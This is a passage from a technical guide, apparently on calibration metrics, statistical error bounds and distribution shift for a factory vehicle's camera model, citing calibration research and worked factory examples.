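Smooth ECE replaces the hard edges of bins with a weighted average, which removes the jumps those edges cause. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, take each output's residual (1 if right or 0 if wrong, minus the score) and average it with the residuals of outputs with similar scores, giving nearer ones more weight. The width of this averaging equals the calibration error that the method finds, so the user doesn't choose it. Lane explains that a binary search can find this width.

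Smooth ECE approximates the distance from calibration, which Błasiok and colleagues define as the smallest average change to the scores that would make the model perfectly calibrated. They prove that scores and labels alone cannot determine this distance. Up to constant factors, a measured value of 0.01 may be compatible with true distances from 0.01 to 0.1. For people who still want to use binned ECE, they suggest shifting all bin boundaries by the same random amount and adding the average bin width, which is 0.1 with ten bins. The result is an upper bound on the distance.

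The table applies these measures to the examples of cancelling and rare errors. Both examples assume unlimited data, and the rare-error example also assumes that the other 99% of outputs are perfectly calibrated.

| Measure | Cancelling errors | Rare errors at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten equal-width bins | 0 | 0.005 |
| ECE, two equal-mass bins | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| Reliability term of the Brier score, by exact score | 0.0064 | 0.0025 |
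| Kolmogorov-Smirnov error | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| Smooth ECE | about 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Distance from calibration | at most 0.04 | at most 0.005 |
| Error rate at the highest score | 9% | 50% |

Several measures repair the cancellation. None of the averages repairs the averaging.

### Small errors and bad decisions

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, show that a threshold rule can fail even when the model's distance from calibration is small. In a factory version of their example, the path is clear in 95% of frames, and the model reports "path clear" for all of them, with a score of 0.949 when the path is clear and 0.951 when it is blocked. A constant score of 0.95 would be perfectly calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.001. ECE with ten equal-width bins is also about 0.001. Yet a vehicle that drives on only when the score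 is at least 0.95 stops whenever the path is clear and drives on whenever it is blocked.

They propose cutoff calibration error instead. For every interval of scores, it adds up the residuals of the outputs in that interval and divides by the total number of outputs. The error is the largest absolute value among the results. One of these intervals contains every score above the threshold. In this example the error is about 0.048. An analyst can estimate it without assumptions about the model, but the proven margin of error is wide, about 0.22 for 10,000 outputs at 95% confidence. Narrowing it to 0.01 would take about five million outputs. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) extends the idea to many classes, and *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) extends it to decision rules more general than a threshold.

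For ECE itself, no such guarantee is possible. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state that for any estimator of squared ECE and any sample size, there is a population for which the estimate's average error is at least c(1 − c)/2, where c is any score inside the model's range. At c = 0.5, that is 0.125. This happens because hardly any two outputs share a score, so the data cannot rule out a calibration curve that varies sharply between neighbouring scores.

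Their own measure, rankECE, sorts the outputs by score, multiplies each residual by the next one and averages the products. If the model is overconfident in some range, neighbouring residuals there tend to be negative, so their product tends to be positive. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and it comes close if the calibration curve is reasonably smooth. That suits a researcher who wants to avoid false alarms, but a safety analyst needs an upper limit on the error.

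### A bound on the error rate above the threshold

For the stopping rule, the analyst can skip all of these measures and count errors. The form asks what share of "path clear" outputs with a score of at least 0.95 is wrong. Suppose the test set contains n such outputs, k of them wrong. The one-sided 95% binomial bound is the error rate p at which k or fewer errors would occur with a probability of exactly 5%:

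Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i outputs out of n. If the true error rate were higher than p, seeing so few errors would be even less likely. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the solution is p ≈ 3/n. This is called the "rule of three". For example, seeing no errors in 300 independent trials supports a claim that the error rate is at most about 1%, not that it is zero.

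The rule also shows how much testing a claim requires. The table lists the number of independent outputs above the threshold that the analyst needs for 95% confidence:

| Maximum error rate | No errors seen | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 470,000 | about 630,000 |

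The last row is the limit that Groß and colleagues accepted for a supervised vehicle. Their limit for an unsupervised vehicle is 1 in a million, and showing that a model meets it would take about three million outputs without an error.

Now suppose that 6,000 of the factory's test frames had a "path clear" score of at least 0.95, and that 270 of these reports were wrong. The observed rate is 4.5% and the bound is 4.97%, just within the limit of 5%. But the form requires the limit to hold on each type of floor:

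| Floor | Outputs at or above 0.95 | Wrong | Observed rate | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 5,400 | 216 | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Wet | 600 | 54 | 9.0% | 11.2% |

The claim fails on wet floors. The same calculation applies to the form's second requirement, where each blocked frame is a trial and a "path clear" score of 0.95 or above is an error. To claim that the vehicle drives on in at most 1% of encounters with obstacles, the staff would need 299 independent encounters, with the vehicle stopping in all of them.

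Independence is the condition that camera data most easily violate. A pallet in view for three seconds appears in 30 frames at ten frames a second, and a model that is wrong on one of them will probably be wrong on most. If 3,000 frames without an error come from 100 encounters, a cautious analyst sets n to 100, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%.

The form also excludes frames that anyone used to choose the threshold, since someone who tries ten thresholds and reports the best one has had ten chances to be lucky. A simple remedy is to allow the bound for each threshold a 0.5% chance of error instead of 5%, which raises it from 3/n to 5.3/n. At a claimed rate of 1 in 100,000, human labeling mistakes could easily outnumber the model's.

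The only bin in this bound is the score range that the software itself uses. The bound counts only wrong outputs, so errors on either side of the diagonal cannot cancel. It does average over everything above the threshold, so the rare errors at 0.999 would be diluted here too. That is acceptable for the stopping rule, but if the software allowed a higher speed at 0.999, that range would need its own bound. For fusion and risk calculations, the analyst can compute bounds for several narrow score ranges in each operating situation, but this requires many more labelled frames.

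### Keeping ECE for development

ECE has advantages for developers comparing dozens of versions of a model. It takes a few lines of code, it uses every labelled output, and published work almost always reports it. The theoretical objections may also matter less in practice. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) compared binned ECE with a smoothed version that has no jumps, and the two nearly matched on pre-trained image classifiers. Rossellini and colleagues also give an argument for ECE from decision theory. They prove that if the true ECE is small, no remapping of the scores could improve a threshold rule by more than that amount, but the true ECE is hard to know.

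A team that uses ECE in this way should keep the test set and the equal-mass bins the same from version to version, and report the number of outputs, the accuracy and the Brier score alongside the ECE. It also needs to know what ECE chance alone would produce. It can estimate this by keeping the scores, replacing each right-or-wrong result with a random draw that comes out "right" with a probability equal to the score, and recomputing the ECE several hundred times. This gives the range to expect from a perfectly calibrated model on a test set of this size. If the observed ECE lies within that range, the test has not detected any miscalibration, and a difference of that size between two versions is no reason to prefer one of them.

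## Finding which changes in conditions would break the calibration

The factory will change after the tests, and the analyst has to work out in advance which changes matter. That depends on the mechanism of the shift. Some changes leave the scores as trustworthy as before. Others change the error rate by an amount the analyst can calculate from existing data, and the analyst can assess the rest only with new labelled frames.

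### A night shift

Suppose day and night differ as the dry and wet floors did earlier. Of the test outputs scored 0.97, 90% came from the day, and 99% of those were right. The other 10% came from the night, and only 79% of those were right. If the factory then moves the vehicle to an all-night shift, 21% of the outputs scored 0.97 will be wrong instead of 3%, even though the right answer for any given image has not changed.

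This is covariate shift, and a short formula gives its effect. Let w(x) be the frequency of input x in the new conditions divided by its frequency in the old ones, and let a(x) be the chance that the model's output for x is right. Then

new accuracy at score s = old accuracy at score s + Cov(w, a | s) / E(w | s)

where the covariance and the average are taken over the old outputs with score s. Here w is 0 for day and 10 for night, its average is 1, and the covariance is −0.18, which takes the accuracy from 0.97 to 0.79. The same formula works for all outputs above the action threshold if one replaces "score s" with "score of at least 0.95".

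Covariate shift doesn't change the calibration at a given score if the model is right as often on the inputs that become more common as on the others with that score. For example, if the vehicle makes twice as many trips past the paint shop, and at each score the model is right as often there as elsewhere, its scores stay calibrated.

Calibration also survives if all inputs with the same score have the same chance of a right output. Grouping loss measures how much those chances differ. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates it with a calibrated cancer-risk model. Of the people the model scores at 0.6, 60% have cancer, but they could include one subgroup in which everyone has it and another in which only 20% do. In a clinic that saw only the second subgroup, the score would be three times the actual rate.

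For squared error, the expected loss of a score splits into three parts:

expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The grouping loss is the variance of a(x) among inputs with the same score. In the day-night example it is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.18² = 0.0036, while the calibration loss is zero. Covariate shift can change the accuracy by at most the square root of the grouping loss, here 0.06, times the ratio of w's standard deviation to its average. For the all-night shift this limit is 0.06 × 3 = 0.18. The shift changes the accuracy by exactly that much, so no shift with the same ratio could do more harm.

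Ordinary recalibration cannot remove grouping loss, because it gives all outputs with the same old score the same new score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate the loss by using a decision tree on the network's internal features to split the outputs in each score bin into regions, then comparing accuracy between regions. They found substantial grouping loss in most of 15 image classifiers on a set of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. After recalibration, one network was calibrated on average but strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. They found little or no grouping loss on the standard test images.

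Given that last result, an analyst should be wary of trying to rule out calibration problems by measuring grouping loss on the existing test set. The method gives only a lower bound, and it can't detect differences between kinds of input if the test set contains only one kind.

### More obstacles of the same kind

Label shift multiplies the odds at every score by the same factor, and Bayes' rule shows why. The odds that the path is clear at score s are:

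odds(clear | s) = [P(s | clear) / P(s | blocked)] × [P(clear) / P(blocked)]

The first bracket depends only on what clear and blocked paths look like to the model, so label shift leaves it alone. Only the second bracket changes, and therefore

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Suppose the path was clear in 90% of test frames but is clear in only 50% after the factory fills its aisles with pallets. The prior odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1. A "path clear" score of 0.97 used to mean odds of 32.3:1. Now it means odds of 32.3/9, or about 3.6:1, a probability of 0.78.

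| Calibrated score when 90% of paths are clear | Probability of a clear path when 50% are |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 |

The vehicle would need a score of 0.994 for a clear path to be as likely as it used to be at a score of 0.95. The gap between the "clear" and "blocked" logits would have to be 5.14 instead of 2.94. If obstacles became rarer instead, the scores would be too low, and the vehicle would merely stop more often than necessary.

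Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, prove that the same correction holds for bins of outputs with similar scores. The analyst can therefore start from the share of correct outputs observed in a bin, even if the original scores were not calibrated. But the correction can magnify an error in that share. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error keeps its size in log-odds but may grow or shrink in probability. If the true share was 0.96 rather than 0.97, the corrected value should be 0.73 rather than 0.78, so an error of one percentage point grows to more than five. The general bound that Podkopaev and Ramdas prove is looser, and in this example it allows the original error to grow 18-fold even if the analyst knows the new class frequencies exactly.

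Label shift is less of a problem for the form's second requirement, the limit on the share of blocked frames reported as clear. That share depends only on what blocked frames look like, so label shift doesn't change it, although the vehicle will meet more obstacles.

All this depends on the obstacles being of the same kind. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider label shift a reasonable assumption when the class causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and pallets cause pictures of pallets in the same way. But if the extra pallets stand in a darker aisle, or in stacks that hide one another, the pictures typical of "blocked" have changed and the odds correction no longer applies.

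### New rules and washed-out frames

The calibration can also break if the site manager decides to count an empty pedestrian lane as blocked. Suppose that 6% of the "path clear" outputs with a score of 0.97 show that lane empty, and that all of these were correct before the decision. The accuracy at that score then drops from 97% to 91%, but no statistic of the unlabelled frames changes. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) describes a similar case, in which two possible new populations differ only in their labels, so no amount of labelled old data and unlabelled new data can show how to classify the new data.

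Right answers can also change without anyone changing a rule. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats the right answer for a given input as probabilistic, which allows for hidden causes. For example, glare from a skylight may turn a frame almost entirely white. The same white frame is more likely to hide a pallet during a rush, because the aisle is busier. An analyst would therefore be wrong to classify glare as a covariate shift and assume that the error rate on white frames will stay constant.

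### Inputs unlike any in the test set

Every calculation so far reuses old frames. If the factory starts wrapping its pallets in black film and the test set contains none, there are no frames to reuse and w(x) divides by zero. The model still produces a score, but by extrapolation, and its record on bare pallets is no evidence about wrapped ones. The glove over the lens is an extreme case of this problem. New lamps, a worn lens or an unfamiliar type of vehicle may be just as far from the old data without looking strange to a person.

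Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, ran into this problem with language models that rate whether an answer is correct. They tried to carry a recalibration from one kind of task to another by giving more weight to the old examples that resembled the new ones. But a simple classifier could tell old texts from new ones almost perfectly, so the two sets hardly overlapped, and the weighted recalibration had the same average error as the unweighted one. The weights didn't reveal this lack of overlap because they came out nearly equal, which would normally suggest a mild shift.

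### What importance weighting guarantees

Importance weighting turns old labelled data into an estimate for new conditions. It rests on an identity:

average loss in the new conditions = average of w(x) × loss over the old data

The loss can be the squared error of the score, or 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. Afrin and Shihab prove the identity for covariate shift. The identity requires that the right answers for each input have the same probabilities as before, that every kind of new input also occurs in the old data, and that w is known exactly.

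Suppose staff have labelled 1,000 outputs that scored 0.97, 900 from the day and 100 from the night, and the factory plans to split the vehicle's work equally between day and night. Each daytime output gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each night-time output a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted accuracy is 89%. Weighting needs no new frames, but it makes the estimate less precise. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is 360 here. For an all-night shift it is 100, the number of night-time outputs, because weighting adds no information about the night.

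Afrin and Shihab tested weighting on artificial shifts built from real records, so they knew the mechanism behind each shift. The table gives the average Brier score after recalibration (lower is better). The estimated corrections used no labels from the new conditions.

| Artificial shift | Recalibrated on old data only | With estimated correction | With exact correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong covariate shift | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
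| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Changed right answers | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

The strong covariate shift was designed to make weighting matter, and it did. When the right answers changed, even exact weights did not help.

In a factory, the analyst may know w for coarse conditions, such as the share of night work, from the production plan, but has to estimate it for images as a whole. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) object that two established methods need new weights for every new type and intensity of image corruption (*Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*).

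### Preparing for many shifts at once

Multicalibration offers a way to prepare for many shifts without knowing which will occur. Let y be 1 if an output is right and 0 if it is wrong, let p(x) be its score, and suppose that on the old data

|E[w(x) × (y − p(x))]| ≤ α

for every weighting w in some family. By the identity above, the left side is the gap between average accuracy and average score in the conditions that w describes. One set of scores therefore has a small average error under every shift in the family. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, build on this to show that a single predictor can nearly match estimates reweighted for each new population. If the true weighting is not in the family, the guarantee loosens by the distance to the nearest member.

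They tested this on two American health surveys. The task was to predict deaths over 15 years in one survey from labelled data in the other, which had a different mix of ages and ethnic groups. Using the labelled survey's death rate unchanged gave an error of 10.1 percentage points. Reweighting reduced that to 2.4, an ordinary machine-learning model to 1.1, and the same model after multicalibration to 0.5. For people aged 75 and over, however, the error rose from 0.5 to 2.2 points. The guarantee also depends on the choice of family. In another test, on voting, a version that used decision trees to look for miscalibrated groups worked well for tree-like shifts but made considerable errors on smoother ones.

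Kim and colleagues' result also concerns averages, because it uses a weaker variant of multicalibration that does not require scores to be right at each level. Overconfidence at 0.97 and underconfidence at 0.6 can cancel out in an average, and the stopping rule depends on the high scores. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) shows that calibration at each level can also carry over to shifted data if the model was multicalibrated on combinations of the possible shifts with the groups and score levels of interest.

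Their work also shows that a small tolerance α can allow a large error in a small subgroup. For a shift that leaves only one subgroup, the guarantee limits the error to α divided by that subgroup's share of the old data. In the night example, the violation on the old data is 0.1 × (0.97 − 0.79) = 0.018, so a supplier who promised multicalibration to within 0.02 would be keeping that promise even though the scores are 18 points too high at night. To limit the error at night to 1 point, the analyst has to ask for a tolerance of 0.001.

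### Why unlabelled images cannot identify the mechanism

It would be convenient to let the vehicle collect unlabelled frames in the new conditions and infer from them what has changed. A small example shows why this fails. Suppose the model gives only two outputs, "path clear, 0.97" and "path blocked", and that 1,000 test frames divide as follows:

| Output | Path clear | Path blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
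| "Path clear, 0.97" | 873 | 27 | 900 |
| "Path blocked" | 27 | 73 | 100 |

A month later, only 62% of outputs are "path clear", down from 90%. If the vehicle is visiting more places that look occupied, and a given picture is as likely to show a clear path as before, this is covariate shift, and "path clear" is still right 97% of the time. But label shift would also produce 62% if the share of clear paths had fallen from 90% to 50%, since 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.62. "Path clear" would then be right only 78% of the time. More unlabelled outputs would make the 62% estimate more precise, but would not show whether "path clear" is right 97% or 78% of the time.

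Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, even with perfect knowledge of the old population and the new inputs, nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy unless assumptions about the shift fix the probability of each answer for each new input. They also present a method that predicts accuracy on unlabelled data two to four times more accurately than earlier methods, but acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts. The method could warn of a drop in accuracy, but a safety argument that relied on it would have to defend the assumption behind it.

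The same limit applies to calibration. Afrin and Shihab imagine a new population where all inputs are identical and the event being predicted has a probability of either 1/4 or 3/4. Unlabelled data look the same in both cases, so any procedure that uses only those data gives the same score in both, and in one of them that score is off by at least 1/4. They also show that comparing accuracy before and after a shift can miss a loss of calibration. If events scored 0.25 start to happen 75% of the time, and events scored 0.75 start to happen 25% of the time, a model's accuracy can stay at 50% while its calibration error rises from 0 to 0.5.

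*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states that types of shift are generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data. The analyst therefore has to use knowledge of the factory to identify the mechanism behind a shift.

### Working through the operating domain

People who know the factory can supply that knowledge before anything changes. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes dividing the operating domain into situations. For example, two values each for rain, wind and time of day give eight situations. The overall failure rate is then the same kind of weighted sum that Salay and colleagues use. The method assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within a situation. It also gives each situation an uncertainty that shrinks as observations accumulate. With two possible outcomes and the usual settings, this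 uncertainty is 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of observations, so it is 1 with no observations and 0.01 after 198.

For the factory vehicle, the analyst can go through the changes that might happen before the form expires:

1. List the features of the operating domain, such as lamps, floor, lens, traffic, types of load and site rules, and ask the site staff how each could change.
2. For each change, check whether the labelled test set contains frames like the ones it would produce. If it doesn't, mark the change as needing new data.
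3. Ask whether staff would still give the old frames the same labels. If not, the right answers have changed.
4. Decide what stays constant: the error rate within each situation (covariate shift) or the appearance of each class (label shift). Write down the reason.
5. Recalculate the error rate above the threshold for the new conditions, with a new statistical bound.

| Foreseeable change | Mechanism | Can existing data settle it? |
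|---|---|---|
| All-night shift, same lamps | Covariate shift | Yes, with enough labelled night frames |
| More pallets of the same kind | Label shift | Yes, given the new share of blocked paths |
| More pallets and more night work | Both | Only with clear and blocked frames from both day and night |
| Empty pedestrian lane counts as blocked | Changed right answers | Yes, if staff relabel the old frames |
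| Gradual lens wear | Covariate shift, then unfamiliar inputs | Only up to the wear present in the test set |
| Pallets in black film | Unfamiliar inputs | No |

A shift that no monitor could detect may be among the easiest to deal with, provided someone tells the analyst about it. In the pedestrian lane example, the pictures have not changed, so the old ones are still good evidence once they have new labels.

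If the production plan doesn't specify the new mix of situations, the analyst can bound the error rate in each situation separately and use the highest bound. This bound holds for any mix of those situations, as long as the error rate within each one stays constant. With eight situations, a joint confidence of 95% and an error-rate limit of 5%, the analyst needs 99 independent, error-free outputs above the threshold in each situation, compared with 59 for a single claim.

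Staff will sometimes disagree about the mechanism. In the example with 62% "path clear" outputs, one person might blame a new route and another a backlog of pallets. The analyst should then plan for the worse figure, 78%, until someone labels some of the new frames. Fifty independent "path clear" frames would be enough to tell the explanations apart, since they would contain one or two errors if the new route is the cause and about eleven if the backlog is.

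## How far calibration degraded when it was tested on shifted data

For some changes on the analyst's list, such as black film or heavy lens wear, there is no substitute for new labelled frames. Before anyone collects them, it helps to know how much comparable changes have degraded other models' calibration. Researchers have measured this on photographs, text, advertising records, patients and road scenes, and the results ranged from no measurable degradation to a predicted death rate nearly three times the real one.

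### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues ran the comparison that most later work starts from. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then distorted the test images with 16 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five intensities each. They compared seven ways of producing scores, including these four:

- the plain softmax output
- temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number fitted on clean held-out data
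- an ensemble, which averages ten separately trained networks
- dropout, which averages many predictions made with random parts of the network switched off

They also tested a model that predicts clicks on online advertisements, using a dataset of 37 million records published by the company Criteo. They created the shift by replacing a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones. The table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the ECE across all shifted versions of each dataset.

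| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.041 / 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.055 / 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.044 / 0.100 / 0.141 |
| Dropout | 0.021 / 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.017 / 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.043 / 0.085 / 0.116 |

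Temperature scaling lost much of its advantage as the shift grew. On CIFAR-10, its lower-quartile ECE was 61% below that of the plain softmax, but its upper-quartile ECE was only 38% below. It beat the ensemble on the mildest shifts and was clearly worse on the severe ones. On the advertising data, it had a higher ECE than the plain output at every quartile. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020) likewise found that standard recalibration gave very low calibration errors on clean ImageNet data but left models increasingly overconfident as the shift grew.

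These quartiles mix mild and severe corruptions. *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization* (Krishnan and Tickoo, 2020) gives CIFAR-10 figures for the highest corruption intensity alone. The median ECE was 0.30 for the plain softmax, 0.18 with temperature scaling and 0.10 for the ensemble. But for a quarter of the corruption types, even the ensemble's ECE was about 0.26 or more.

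In the text experiment, Ovadia and colleagues trained a model to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics, then gave it posts on ten other topics and sentences from an unrelated collection. None of these inputs belonged to any of the model's classes, so the test could show only whether the scores fell. Ensembles did best, while two of the other methods gave more high-scoring wrong answers than the plain softmax. In a test on genetic sequences, the researchers mixed ten familiar classes of bacteria with 60 unfamiliar ones. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the outputs scored 0.9 or above were right. That figure depends on the proportion of unfamiliar inputs, so it does not carry over to a factory.

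### Newer networks and natural shifts

Two years later, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Calibration still generally got worse as corruption increased, but more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which don't use the convolutions of older networks. In most families, the larger models were better calibrated than the small ones under shift, although slightly worse calibrated on clean images. For some families, calibration worsened so slowly that the authors considered the loss of accuracy the more serious problem in practice.

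Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on clean data usually does not predict good calibration on shifted data, but they mostly compared methods applied to the same network. The later study compared families of networks and found that those best calibrated on clean images tended to be best calibrated on shifted images too. A supplier can therefore cite clean-data results as a reason for choosing an architecture, but those results give little evidence that recalibrated scores will stay calibrated when the lighting changes.

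Tests on clean data can miss differences in calibration between newer pretrained models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared models pretrained on satellite imagery with general-purpose image models and found that their calibration was similar on clean data. Under three corruptions at five severities, the satellite models had the larger ECE in all 15 combinations, and the difference was always towards overconfidence. The study does not establish that the pretraining data caused this difference.

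Some tests use natural shifts, which are not generated by computer. Salvador and colleagues tested a 50-layer ImageNet network on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected to resemble the original as closely as possible. The ECE was between 3% and 9%, depending on how the images were selected. On black-and-white sketches of the same classes it was 22%, and temperature scaling reduced it only to 16%. *M-PFT* (2026) reports much smaller errors for vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. The average ECE over four natural shifts, including sketches, was 3.9% without any adaptation and 2.0% with the best method. The figure for sketches alone could be higher.

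### Hospitals and years

Medicine has the longest record of what happens to scores in actual use. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. An analysis of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011 compared its predictions with the outcomes:

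| | Average predicted risk | Observed mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| End of the period | 7.6% | 2.8% |

The model ranked patients about as well at the end as at the start, so monitoring only its AUROC would have missed the drift in its predictions from 1.4 to 2.7 times the real rate. Researchers found the same pattern in kidney injury models that they built on American veterans' records from 2003 and followed until 2012.

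Differences between places can be as large as those between years. Van Calster and colleagues also cite a test of a COVID-19 mortality model on 24 patient cohorts from 16 countries. Overall, deaths were 65% of the number the model predicted. For a new cohort, the 95% prediction interval for this percentage ran from 23% to 189%, so a hospital adopting the model could not have known whether it would predict too many deaths or too few.

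A calibration slope below 1 means that a model's predictions are too extreme at both ends of the scale. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports a slope of 0.304 for a thyroid cancer model in patients from another location, although its AUROC stayed close to 0.90. With that slope, and ignoring any error in the average prediction, a prediction of 0.99 corresponds to a real probability of only about 0.80.

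Drift sometimes does only mild damage to calibration. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, which used a Silesian intensive-care registry covering 2010 to 2020, found calibration slopes near 1 and an error mainly in the overall level of risk, which re-estimating the baseline risk can correct. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* studied a childhood heart complication that occurred in 2.4% of patients at one hospital and 9.7% at the other. It traced the model's miscalibration to that difference and adjusted only the model's constant term. This kind of shift is close to the case of more pallets of the same kind.

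The word "overestimated" can mislead in this literature, because EuroSCORE overestimated the risk of death and was therefore underconfident about survival. At the end of the period it gave patients an average 92.4% chance of surviving, and 97.2% survived. Deaths had become rarer. The equivalent in the factory would be fewer obstacles, so the model would overestimate the chance of an obstacle and cause only needless stops. If the aisles became fuller, it would underestimate that chance and could miss necessary stops.

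### Object detectors in bad weather

The published tests closest to the factory's situation used road scenes. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime images and tested them on real images of fog, rain, snow and night. Detection quality is mean average precision, and the last column gives its loss relative to clear weather.

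| Detector | ECE in clear weather | Highest ECE in the other conditions | Loss of detection quality at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.015 (snow) | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.017 (snow) | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 (fog) | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.284 (rain) | 50% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.579 (night) | 63% |

The three YOLO detectors were, if anything, slightly better calibrated in bad conditions, but at night they lost more than half of their detection quality. When YOLOv8m reported a person at night, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 74% in clear weather. However, it found only 32% of the people in the images, down from 54%. The ECE left out the missed people because they had no confidence scores, so an analyst who looked only at calibration could wrongly conclude that the detectors were safe to use for night driving.

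Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set a detector's score threshold so that it would miss at most 20% of objects. A threshold chosen on clear days missed 28% to 36% at night. Choosing a separate threshold for each night condition brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a vehicle to stop for each one and still drive. On another dataset, a single threshold for all weather missed 25% of objects in fog, while separate thresholds kept misses within the limit with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

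Neither study reports whether the scores of the boxes the detectors output were too high or too low. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new surroundings, reports that both happen and that the direction can vary with the object's class, its size and the region. Studies of image classifiers usually find overconfidence under corruption, so it is the sensible default assumption for a camera model, but the analyst needs to check the direction of the error for each condition.

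### How much a corruption test can prove

With artificial corruptions, any change in the scores comes from the corruption, because the same image, with the same correct answer, appears at every intensity. Mahin and colleagues took their clear images from one dataset and their bad-weather images from another, so some of the loss they measured may come from different cameras and streets rather than the weather.

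Synthetic corruptions are a limited test because they change only an image's pixels. They don't introduce a new kind of pallet, fill the aisles or make people walk differently, and "intensity 3" corresponds to no particular amount of dust on a lens. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that AugMix, a training method that distorts images heavily, performed well on synthetic corruptions but poorly on WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts. Corrupted copies of CIFAR and ImageNet remain a standard test, and *TrustMix* (2026) uses them for its image classifiers. They cannot supply the error rate for a particular building, but they seem more trustworthy for comparing architectures, since *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found largely the same ordering of families on natural shifts. One failure under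 realistic dimming is enough to refute a claim that the scores stay calibrated in any light, but passing tests on 16 corruptions supports calibration only under those corruptions.

An average across several shifts can hide a severe failure under one of them. Salvador and colleagues also tested models on 12 pairings of image styles, such as product photographs and clip art. The average ECE was 14%, but individual pairings ranged from 5% to 28%. *Cal-DETR* (2023) applies random corruptions at random severities to its test images and gives one figure for all of them. If 15 corruptions gave an ECE of 0.02 and the sixteenth gave 0.40, the average would be 0.044, which would not reveal that the scores were useless under one corruption.

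Shift can also inflate the measured ECE without any change in calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* points out that the upward bias from small samples depends on accuracy. In a bin of fixed size, the gap between confidence and accuracy that arises by chance is about three times as large at 50% accuracy as at 97%. This bias matters little with the tens of thousands of images in the usual benchmarks, but with a few hundred factory frames it could look like degraded calibration.

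### A shift test for the factory vehicle

The analyst's own test should count errors above the threshold rather than compute an ECE, and its conditions should be ones that can occur in this factory. Artificial corruptions are useful at the start, because they are cheap: staff can run hundreds of them on existing frames and see which ones produce wrong "path clear" outputs with high scores. They then stage the most damaging ones on the shop floor. Twelve combinations might look like this:

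| Condition | Levels to test | What staff record |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Half the lamps off; emergency lighting only | Light at floor level, in lux |
| Lens | One week of dust; four weeks | Days since cleaning |
| Floor | Damp; standing water | Water spread per square metre |
| Low sun | Loading door half open; fully open | Time and direction of the sun |
| Four pairs of the above | The harsher level of each | As above |

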